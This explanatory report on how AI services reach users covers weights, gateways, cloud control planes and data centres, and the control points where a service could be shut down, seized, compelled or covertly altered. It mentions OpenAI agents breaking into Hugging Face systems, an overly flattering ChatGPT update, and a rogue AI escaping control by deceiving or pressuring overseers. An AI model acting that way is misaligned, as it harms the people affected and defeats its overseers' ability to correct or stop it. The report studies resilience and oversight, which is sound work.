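# Control points for shutting down or seizing AI services in an emergency

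## How an AI service reaches its users

An AI service is a running AI model that people reach over a network, together with the machines, accounts and staff that keep it running. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known. Claude, from Anthropic, and Gemini, from Google, work in much the same way. Each reply depends on a chain of organisations, from an electricity supplier to the maker of the app on the user's phone, and many of them are separate from the company whose name is on the screen.

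A control point is any place in that chain where someone can stop, restrict, redirect or alter the service. A chokepoint is a control point with few or no substitutes, so that holding it affects most users. Most control points exist because companies need to bill customers, block abusers and repair faults. In a crisis, the people who hold them may be able to shut a service off, take it over, or make its operators run it on terms they have refused. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that American policymakers have proposed requiring "AI kill switches" and that some of the proposals would let officials order their use. What such an order could achieve depends on how the parts of the chain are connected.

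### Weights and inference

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer sets them through training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 284 billion weights, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), an engineering report on running it. Most of the weights take up half a byte or one byte each, so the model takes up somewhere between 142 and 284 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

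Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run a copy of it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access to the models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, which makes its models "open-weight". Anyone can download an open-weight model, so no single operator can switch off every copy.

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), calculates a probability for each possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Inference does not change the model's weights, so copies in different buildings can run independently.

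### One request, step by step

An accountant who wants an AI assistant to check a contract might send her request from a chat app, a web page, or an accounting program whose maker has added AI features. An agent, which is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, can also send requests on its own. The accounting program and the agent both reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The software's maker controls this first link, usually under an app store's rules, and can withdraw the AI features from its customers.

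Her device then looks up the service's address in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and sends the encrypted request through her internet provider, long-distance carriers and the exchange points where networks meet. These companies cannot ordinarily read the message, but they can decline to carry it. They also carry everyone else's traffic, so a crude block does damage well beyond the AI service. A more careful block still has to cover every path to the service. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), points out that cutting off a facility means reaching many private parties, and that missing a single path is a problem.

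At the other end, the request reaches the API gateway. According to Modular, a company that makes inference software, the gateway checks who is asking, limits how much each customer may send and decides which copy of the model handles the request. It checks credentials, which are keys, tokens or accounts that prove a person or program may use or administer a system. For the accountant, this is a login. For a software company, it is typically an API key, a string of characters that its program sends with each request. Some credentials expire quickly. Short-term keys for the version of Claude sold through Amazon's cloud business last at most 12 hours, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Platform on AWS*. Whoever runs the gateway can cut off one customer or all of them without changing the model.

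The choice of which server handles a request affects what users get. In August 2025 a routing error sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long texts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) put the share at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Users received worse answers, with no notice that anything had changed. The company took a month to deploy a fix, partly because it had trouble telling the early complaints from the usual feedback. The error was accidental, but someone who controlled the routing could do the same thing on purpose, and for chosen users.

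The request then reaches an inference server, which, as Modular describes it, loads the model, connects it to the hardware and returns the output. The hardware consists of accelerators, which are chips built for this kind of arithmetic. The most familiar type is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Anthropic splits each of its large models across tens of chips or more, and uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. The developer may run the servers, or a cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet, may run them. This is the most sensitive link in the chain because the servers hold a working copy of the weights. A person with full administrative access could replace the model as well as stop it.

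Cloud companies also need to start those servers, assign them work and replace them when they fail, which they do with management software called the control plane. Amazon Web Services' *Control planes and data planes* explains that the control plane creates, changes and deletes machines, while the data plane is the running machine that does the work customers pay for. Developers have a similar layer for the clusters, or groups of servers, that they run. The two planes are supposed to fail separately, but OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes an afternoon in December 2024 when an overloaded control plane left the company's servers unable to find one another and took down all its services. Every customer on the machines depends on the few employees who hold administrator credentials for this software.

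All of this sits in a data centre, a building full of servers with cooling, network links and an electricity supply. The cloud company may own the building or lease space from a colocation company, which houses several tenants' machines in the same building. A local utility and a grid operator deliver the power, and on-site backup covers interruptions. Cutting power to a shared site would also stop the other tenants' services. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it was using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude and had secured up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

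The answer returns by the same route, often after one more check. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, screens both the request and the reply for harmful content in real time and filters them according to configured thresholds. Whoever sets those thresholds can restrict what the service will discuss without shutting it down. The gateway records the usage for billing, and the text appears on the accountant's screen a few words at a time.

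Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control at a given level the "intervention owner," and note that this party may not be the technology's developer or owner. How often the developer is the intervention owner depends on how the model reaches its customers.

### Four ways to host a model

| Arrangement | Who runs the inference servers | Who checks credentials | What the developer can stop unaided |
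|---|---|---|---|
| Served by its developer | The developer, often on rented machines | The developer, sometimes with a cloud partner | The whole service |
| Resold through a cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company | Deliveries of new versions |
| Licensed for private deployment | The customer, or a host it hires | The customer | Usually only updates and support |
| Downloaded and run locally | Whoever downloaded it | Whoever downloaded it, if anyone | Nothing already downloaded |

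The first two rows can be hard to tell apart, and Amazon's cloud has a product in each. In the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the model while AWS handles login and billing, so either company could turn a customer away. In the older product, Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates everything. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after the developer delivers its model, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that belong to the Bedrock team and that the developer cannot enter. Similarly, Microsoft's hosted copies of OpenAI's models do not interact with any service that OpenAI runs.

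A developer wanting to stop a resold model would therefore have to ask the cloud company to act, or rely on a contract that requires it to. The same separation protects customers when the developer's own service has a fault. One of the faults that Anthropic reported in 2025 corrupted answers on its own API but did not affect the resold copies. Customers can also hold accounts with both companies and switch between them, since the Claude Platform on AWS uses a separate pool of capacity from Bedrock and from Anthropic's direct service.

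In a private deployment, the model runs on servers the customer controls. Poolside, a developer of coding models, documents installations on GPUs inside the customer's own environment, which suits a bank or ministry that will not send its data out. The developer's control over such a copy is mostly legal. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency in which a mid-sized firm licenses secret weights, trains them further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware. It is unclear how common such licences are for the most capable models.

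An open-weight model may have no licence-holder for the authorities to contact. A cloud company can host such a model behind an ordinary gateway, and customers who use it that way depend on the company as they would for any other product. But someone who runs the model on their own machine needs no login or connection. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's own technical report, makes the stronger claim that the larger V4 model, in its most intensive mode, matches leading closed models on many measures of reasoning. Epoch AI's figure is the safer guide because it is independent, but even by that measure, capable AI would remain available after every closed service was shut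 down.

### Why running a model takes less than making one

Engineers use a rule of thumb to estimate how much computation a model needs. If the model uses *N* weights for each token, producing one token takes about 2*N* operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Training takes about 6*N* operations for each token of training text, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations, as many as producing 3*D* tokens. If *D* is ten trillion, a thousand-token answer takes roughly one thirty-billionth of the computation used in training.

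Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. DeepSeek-V3's developer reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, a figure quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). A single server with eight of the same GPUs would have needed about 40 years. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* reports running the newer V4-Flash on one server with four older-generation AMD accelerators. The server produced about 1,327 tokens a second for 64 simultaneous users, or about 20 tokens a second each, which is faster than most people read. *RedKnot-MLA* (2026) used eight Nvidia GPUs to run the same model. Smaller models need even less hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models equal to the best of 6 to 12 months before, but warned that small models often do better on benchmarks than in real use.

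The chips that train a model must also be linked so they can keep exchanging results, whereas separate copies of a finished model never need to communicate. A training site is therefore large, uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. Colgan and colleagues describe the sites that could run the finished model as "more numerous, smaller and less visible". Regulation has mostly focused on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that thresholds such as those in the EU's AI Act apply to the computing power used in training.

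Two things limit this argument. One server can run a copy for a small organisation, but it cannot serve a country, and a service with hundreds of millions of users still needs a fleet of servers that few companies own. Inference also requires more computing as models gain ability by reasoning at length or by trying a problem many times, and *Beyond Training* notes that the cost sometimes approaches that of a small training run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that rapid growth of this kind in deployed models would make open-weight models less important, presumably because a downloaded file is of little use without the chips to run it well. He also expects such growth to reduce the need for power-intense data centres, which would leave computing more scattered.

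### Who relies on these services

OpenAI says that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and over 100 million customers pay for it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. Weekly users numbered 100 million in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Google counts a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, gives both figures but cautions against comparing them with OpenAI's, because monthly counts include people who visit only once or twice. Many people use several services, so adding the totals together would count them more than once. The totals also do not measure how much people depend on a service, since someone who asks for a recipe once a week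 counts the same as someone who cannot do their job without it.

Business use is a better measure of what a shutdown would disrupt. OpenAI had over 9 million paying business users in February 2026, and by July business clients brought in 40% of its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). Anthropic reported in April 2026 that more than 100,000 customers run Claude on Bedrock alone. Many of these customers are companies that build the model into their own products, so an interruption would also affect people who have never opened an account with an AI developer and may not know they are using an AI model.

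Public evidence shows more about how governments reach AI models than about how much they use them. AWS directs organisations to its Bedrock service if they need certain American security approvals, including FedRAMP High, for sensitive unclassified federal data, and Impact Levels 4 and 5, which the Defense Department uses for its own data. An agency that follows this advice runs Claude on servers that Amazon operates and Anthropic cannot access. The agency could keep using Claude if Anthropic's own service failed, but would lose it if Amazon withdrew the model.

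## Shutting a service down, taking it over and compelling its use

Losing an AI service and losing control of it are different dangers, and a safeguard against one can make the other worse. If Amazon withdraws Claude from a government agency, the agency knows at once and can look for another supplier. If a faction takes over the servers, Claude keeps answering, and the agency may not notice that anyone has changed Claude's instructions. A faction here means a group that acts for itself in a struggle over who governs, whether it holds office, commands troops, runs a company or works inside one.

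### Three aims and their neighbours

A shutdown makes a service unavailable to some or all users, temporarily or permanently. Shutdowns vary in scope, and Feldgoise and colleagues contrast disconnecting a single chip with disconnecting a whole data centre. A takeover lets someone run and direct a service in place of its rightful operator. Compelled use leaves the operator in place but forces it to keep running the service on terms it has refused. Takeover and compelled use are worth attempting only if the service keeps working, so anyone attempting either has to leave the machines intact and keep at least some of the staff.

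The word "rightful" matters in the definition of a takeover. A court-appointed administrator running a bankrupt AI company is its rightful operator, but a chief executive who keeps running a company after its board has validly dismissed him is not, even though nothing on the servers has changed.

Throttling is milder than a shutdown. The service stays up, but the operator slows it, rations requests or substitutes a weaker model. The United States similarly degraded the civil GPS signal on purpose until 2000. Chavez (2026) argues in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that Washington should try steps such as throttling before it cuts off an ally completely.

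Selective denial is a partial shutdown that cuts off opponents while the person who orders it and their allies keep the service. This makes it more useful in a power struggle than a complete shutdown, which cuts off everyone, including the person who orders it. A complete shutdown makes more sense as a response to an accident.

Covert alteration changes what a model tells people without informing them. Someone could do it through the weights, the model's standing instructions, the content filters or the routing of requests. It does not require a takeover, since one employee with the right access might manage it while the company believed it was in control. The extreme case would be a model secretly trained to serve one person. People can respond to a shutdown they notice by complaining, suing or switching to another service, but they will go on trusting an altered model's answers if they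 do not notice the change.

| Action | Does the service keep working? | Who runs it afterwards? | Can users tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Not for the users it covers | Nobody, or the same operator for everyone else | Yes |
| Selective denial | Yes, except for opponents | Usually the same operator | Opponents can |
| Throttling | Yes, but worse | The same operator | Often, though it may look like a fault |
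| Takeover | Yes | Whoever seized it | Not necessarily |
| Compelled use | Yes | The same operator, against its will | Only if someone discloses it |
| Covert alteration | Yes | The same operator, or whoever seized it | Rarely |

Ordinary misuse falls outside all of these. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A state-sponsored group passed its requests to the company's coding agent off as defensive security testing, then used the agent against roughly thirty organisations. The group directed the agent as any customer would, and Anthropic never lost control of the service.

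### Who might try

A lawful government usually acts through written orders. Chavez describes two American powers that apply to AI companies. Sanctions let the Treasury bar American firms from doing business with a named person or organisation. Export controls let the Commerce Department block the supply of American technology based on its destination, its use or the type of user, including the user's nationality. A government might use such powers to stop a dangerous service or to deny a service to a hostile state.

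An incumbent who is breaking the law, such as a president who has lost an election and refuses to leave, sends orders from the same offices and with the same signatures as lawful orders. A cloud company's lawyers may have a few hours to decide whether an order is valid. Such an incumbent has reason to prefer selective denial or compelled use over a full shutdown, because his own officials probably rely on the service too.

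A military faction can stop whatever runs in a building by occupying it or forcing a utility to cut the power. Running the service is harder because soldiers lack administrator credentials and a working knowledge of the company's software, so they need help from people they have just threatened.

Company leaders already have nearly everything the soldiers lack, including the model weights, credentials, staff and customers, and they need no official order to act. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* notes that a handful of companies, and sometimes one individual, can extend or withdraw access at will. Junior insiders have fewer of these resources. An administrator could stop or alter a service faster than a general could, but her colleagues can revoke her access once they notice, so she is most likely to succeed with acts that are quick or stay hidden.

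A foreign state might recruit such an insider or steal her credentials, but it may not need to if the company is in its territory. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to the most capable models as a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances. A user in Paris would see an American order as coming from a foreign state, even though a user in Ohio would see it as coming from a lawful government.

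A serious attempt would probably involve several of these people working together, such as a president, a general and a chief executive. How much this helps depends on what each aim requires.

### Why stopping a service takes less than seizing it

Breaking one link stops a route to the user, but a person taking over a service needs every link in at least one route to keep working, and to work for him. Engineers can quantify this kind of difference with fault tree analysis. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey by Ruijters and Stoelinga, traces the method to Bell Labs, which developed it around 1960 to study a ballistic missile. The analyst writes a failure at the top of a diagram and works down to the events that could cause it, joining events with an OR gate if any one of them is enough and with an AND gate if all of them are needed.

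The diagram yields the minimal cut sets, which are groups of failures that together stop the whole system, but leave it running if any one of them is removed. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* equates a minimal cut set that has only one member with a single point of failure. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Minimal Cut Set Approach* counts human failures as well as broken components. This is the right choice for AI services, since an administrator who obeys an unlawful order can stop a route just as a dead power supply can.

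The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a model reaches its users by three independent hosting routes: the developer's own service and two cloud companies. Each route has four links: a data centre, a network connection, a login system and a set of inference servers. To stop the service, someone must break one link on each route. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to pick those links, so the service has 64 minimal cut sets of three links each.

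Suppose each link fails with probability 0.2. All four links on a route hold with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41, so the route fails with probability 1 − 0.41 = 0.59. All three routes fail with probability 0.59³ = 0.21. The service therefore survives about four times in five, even though each route is more likely to fail than not.

Suppose all three routes depend on one licence check, which also fails with probability 0.2. The service survives only if the check and at least one route hold, so the chance of total failure rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.37. The check is a chokepoint and forms a minimal cut set by itself. A fourth route would lower the chance of total failure to 0.30, but adding more routes could never bring it below 0.2.

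Real supply chains have shared components like this. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers depend on the same foundry, cloud platform or energy-constrained region. Similarly, a customer may pay two AI companies that both rent machines from the same cloud provider.

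A takeover, by contrast, needs five conditions together: the weights, enough computing power to run them, valid credentials, skilled staff and users who keep coming. Without users, whoever seized the system would have a model but no service. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the takeover succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If each had a probability of 0.2, like the links in the example, the figure would be about 3 in 10,000. For an even chance, each would need a probability of about 0.87. This favours the defenders, who can prevent a takeover by withholding any one of the five.

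A shutdown is hard to sustain because operators repair broken links and customers move to whatever still works. Keeping a service off for a week means keeping every route broken for the whole week.

Compelled use avoids most of the obstacles to a takeover, because the operator already has the weights, machines, credentials, staff and users. Whoever compels the operator needs it to obey, and needs some way to check that it is obeying. Anyone who has lawful authority, or can convincingly pretend to have it, would probably find this easier than seizing the service.

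### When one person controls several links

The figure of 0.03 assumes that the five conditions succeed or fail independently. Ruijters and Stoelinga give a simple example where this assumption fails. Two inputs to an AND gate each have a probability of 0.1, but they are the same event. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.01, when the true answer is 0.1.

Something similar could happen at an AI company. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the chief executive sides with the faction, and that he can then deliver the weights, computing power, credentials and users. The takeover then also needs the staff to cooperate. If they do so with probability 0.5, it succeeds with probability 0.25, eight times the earlier figure. If they follow him automatically, the probability is 0.5. An order that a cloud company obeys might give the faction less, perhaps only the machines and the copy of the weights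 already on them. If the faction still had to secure the credentials, users and staff separately, the probability would be 0.06, double the original figure.

Shutdowns have the same weakness, because a single order that all three hosting companies obey has the same effect as the shared licence check. Engineers call this a common cause failure and add it to the diagram as an extra event. But Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that no automated method can find common causes from the diagram alone, so the search depends on expert judgement. A company could document three separate hosting routes and overlook that the lawyers at all three hosts would comply with the same letter.

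Dependence can also make a takeover less likely to succeed. If soldiers raid a data centre, engineers may resign, a cloud partner may revoke credentials and customers may leave, all for the same reason. The true probability of success would then be below 0.03. Whether the people in the chain believe the order is legitimate matters a great deal, because that one belief can sway all of them at once.

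The shutdown figures are also limited because they treat failures as accidents. Someone who wants to stop a service will look for the easiest cut set within reach, and a person with authority over the licence check does not need to break three routes. For a deliberate attempt, it is more useful to know how many people would have to cooperate than how often equipment fails.

### Weaponized interdependence

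Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how states use commercial networks to coerce one another. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whatever already has the most connections, and many services become more valuable as more people use them, so traffic gathers at a few hubs. SWIFT, the system banks use to send one another payment instructions, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted a faster replacement for telegrams and telex, but they ended up creating a hub that governments could use against one another.

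A state with authority over a hub can deny others the use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect". It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. Besides having the hub on its territory, the state needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's operators. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could do both things with SWIFT, but that on the internet Washington could only watch the traffic, because it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries out. By June 2026 the United States had a legal instrument for AI models, when an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two of them worldwide.

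Chavez applies the same pair of ideas to American cloud and AI companies, calling them the "kill switch" and the "long arm". Using the first partly undermines the second, because people who have lost access to a service stop sending it requests. A faction that could read its opponents' requests might therefore prefer to leave them connected. Encryption can keep stored data from a provider that does not hold the key, but its protection is limited because a model normally has to process requests in readable form. Chavez reports that confidential computing, which is meant to protect data during processing, is narrowing that gap but has not fully closed it.

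AI services do not fit the theory perfectly. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, whereas someone who uses Gemini loses little if everyone else prefers Claude. Concentration in AI seems to result more from the cost of chips and data centres. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites earlier research that found computing power unusually easy to govern because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a very concentrated industry. How much leverage this gives also depends on how long a customer needs to find or build a replacement.

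*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, which reprints Farrell and Newman's 2019 article, tests their theory on finance, energy, telecommunications and other fields. In the introduction, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (2020) complains that commentators now describe almost anything as "weaponized". He also points to attempts that achieved little. Russia won only uneven concessions from its control of gas pipelines. China withheld rare-earth exports from Japan in 2010, which weakened its own capacity to coerce in the long run. Drezner concludes that control of a hub makes a state more likely to try coercion but does not guarantee that it will work, and that overusing a hub may drive others away from it.

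He adds that hubs are fragile in fields open to disruptive innovation and more durable where entry requires huge fixed investment. AI has both features, so the theory does not clearly predict how long a company's position will last.

The usual remedy is to have more than one supplier. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper about Hungary's battery industry, argues that no one controls a chokepoint if a country can obtain a critical input through several channels. The channels must also be independent of each other at every stage of supply, as the licence check in the worked example shows, so the paper's claim is too optimistic. The paper also warns that whoever controls a hub will resist its customers' efforts to diversify.

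The theory is about states that coerce other states. In a struggle inside one country, a faction willing to break the law can invent the authority it lacks, while a lawful government can't act without a suitable statute, which Washington lacked for the internet in 2019. The faction still needs operators who will carry out its orders, so their willingness to refuse provides some of the restraint that legal limits otherwise would.

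### Three hard cases

The definitions fit an open-weight model less well, because nobody can recall its copies. The three aims apply to services, each of which has an operator, machines and users. A government can make one cloud company stop hosting an open-weight model, which shuts down one service while the others carry on. There may still be few hosts, because some models are so large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At half a byte each, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can run at a useful speed. Woodward and Rogoyski think people commonly underestimate both how capable open-weight models are and how politically exposed they are as a fallback for countries without their own models.

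Open-weight models also change the value of a takeover. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government assessment in which the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their system-level safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. A faction that wanted only the capability could settle for the weaker model instead of seizing a service. However, downloading a model would not give it another company's users or their trust in a familiar name.

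A service that keeps running but refuses one side is harder to classify, because it is shut down for the people refused while most users see nothing wrong. SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of Starlink, its satellite internet service, during the war with Russia. Chavez notes that this required no American order, since the company controlled the service and set the terms. This was therefore selective denial by company leaders. If SpaceX had refused to impose the limits and a government had forced it to, the case would also count as compelled use. Ukrainian soldiers would have lost the same connections either way, but the remedy would differ, because only law or politics can restrain a government, while a better contract might restrain a company.

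The International Criminal Court's experience shows how hard it can be to establish who cut off a service. After the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, he reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected that testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. If those reports are right, the threat of losing the whole service was enough to make the court disconnect one of its own users.

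A threat can get results without being carried out, though it is not a shutdown, since every user still has the service. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The next day, by Chavez's account, MBaer withdrew its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in trouble with its own regulator, so the American proposal may only have hastened its closure.

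Just Security goes further, arguing that dependence creates leverage even before anyone makes a threat. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because a threat that succeeds leaves no outage to record. A count of shutdowns therefore understates how often people have used control points to get their way. Drezner observes that even weak threats have lasting effects, because potential targets spend money guarding against them. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if a government forces the company to stop serving them.

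## Controls held by developers, cloud companies and power suppliers

Microsoft's copy of its code in Switzerland would help European partners only if they also had servers, electricity and engineers who knew the software. Different organisations supply these things, and their powers over an AI service vary widely. A developer can refuse a single request, while a utility can disconnect a whole building, although the building may keep running on its own generators.

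Feldgoise and colleagues sort shutdown mechanisms by "intervention level", from chips and buildings up to software and network connections. Each level has its own intervention owners and offers both narrow and broad actions. A network manager, for example, can temporarily block one address or cut the links between many. An official who wants to order a shutdown therefore has to find out where the problem originates, which action would end it with the least disruption, who can carry out that action and how to reach them. The official also needs a way to confirm that the action worked.

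Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in a six-step ladder. They were considering an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, but the same organisations would hold the same powers in a struggle over who governs.

| Rung | Action | Who can take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | The developer or the firm deploying the model | Nobody is watching closely enough to spot hidden activity |
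| 2 | Disconnect the system or revoke its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud company | Some credentials are unknown to any human |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Carriers, internet exchanges, the colocation company | One missed path keeps it online, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
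| 6 | Disconnect it from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system has computing power abroad |

The sixth rung matters only if the others fail. The developer may refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or may have lost control of its own monitoring and credentials. People may also take too long to agree that the situation warrants action. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable AI system could cause all of these failures at once by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. A human faction could do the same, so the six rungs are not independent safeguards.

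### Developers

A developer can use its gateway to refuse a request, slow one customer's requests, revoke an access key or close an account. It can also disable one capability, such as searching the web or running code, and leave the rest of the service working. A block can take effect on the user's next request.

The harm to bystanders depends on who the customer is. Closing a private account affects one person, while revoking a software company's key cuts off everyone who uses its product. A developer can single out a group of users only if it holds the information needed to identify them. Anthropic withdrew its two models worldwide in June 2026 because the export-control order covered foreign nationals and, according to the legal news site Mondaq, the company could not tell them apart from Americans.

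Returning to an earlier model takes longer than blocking a user. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company says it changed the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. That is fast for a model used by hundreds of millions of people, but a long time if the model is doing serious harm. Changing the instructions was much quicker, which also makes it a convenient way to alter the model covertly.

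Human judgement often takes longer than the technical work, as it did with Anthropic's 2025 routing fault. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures would remove the delay, but nobody would have the chance to notice a false alarm before the shutdown.

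An automatic safety system worsened an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on 20 October 2025. AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, run constant health checks and stop using any server that fails one. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), new servers joined the system before their network settings had finished loading, so healthy servers failed the checks and the load balancers removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers restored that capacity by turning off part of the automatic response. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when servers fail health checks. An automatic shutdown system for AI would probably need a similar limit, and whoever could change that limit would also hold a control point.

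Developers seldom need a court's permission to cut off a customer. Anthropic's standard terms, which Mondaq quotes, exclude liability for the customer's losses and let the company suspend access if the law prohibits the service or if providing it would become materially more expensive. A government could therefore trigger a suspension by making the service illegal. Using a British data centre would give a British customer little protection, since the company can shut down the service from abroad. Mondaq notes that software on the customer's own premises is harder to disable, because the supplier needs remote access and the customer may be able to block the command.

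The developer's controls are the most valuable ones for someone who wants to run a service rather than stop it. An engineer who can restore an old model can usually install a different one, and an administrator who can revoke credentials can often issue them. Shutdown mechanisms can also become targets. The Indian Express (2026) reports that experts worry about hackers exploiting a kill switch to get into the system it is supposed to stop. The risk depends largely on whether the mechanism can only turn the service off or also gives its holder access to the machines.

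### Cloud companies

A cloud company can suspend an account or withdraw computing capacity. Suspension is quick, but it also cuts off everything else the customer keeps in the account, including databases and backups. Withdrawing capacity is more like throttling, because a developer that rents from several clouds can move some of its traffic to the others, though not all of it if they have no spare chips.

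Few companies hold this power. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon took about 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Those figures include all kinds of computing, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 large AI computing clusters. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in that dataset in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. About 75% of it was in the United States and 15% in China. The exact shares are uncertain because the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total. Even so, a government trying to control large-scale AI computing would mostly have to work through private companies, and most governments outside the United States would be dealing with companies under American law.

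Accidental outages show how much depends on these companies' internal systems. The largest of 2025 began at Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres late on 19 October, Pacific time. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs several copies of an automatic program in parallel to keep an internal directory of its servers up to date. One copy fell behind and overwrote a new entry with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old entry as out of date, which left no address for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

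Engineers restored the directory in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its connection to many of them and could not clear the backlog. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this, and customers could not reliably start new machines until the following afternoon. Perplexity, an AI search service, went down during the outage, and its chief executive blamed AWS.

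Machines that were already running stayed healthy, so an AI service in the region could in principle have kept answering requests if it did not need the database, more machines or new credentials. Losing the control plane is therefore an unreliable way to stop a service, but it can prevent the rightful operator from managing it. Some customers could not sign in to their accounts, including some trying to manage machines in other parts of the world. AWS also found that its support centre was turning away legitimate users because a system holding account information was returning invalid responses. A faction that wanted to keep a service running while locking out its owner would try to cause a similar loss of access.

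Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for a large share of the world's websites, failed on 18 November 2025. Users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, although the models had not broken down. According to Cloudflare's report, a change to database permissions produced duplicate entries in a file it uses to recognise bots. The file doubled in size, exceeded a limit in the software and caused failures across the network. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and all systems were working normally after almost six. Many customers could not log in to change their settings and route around the problem, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare tool that had also failed.

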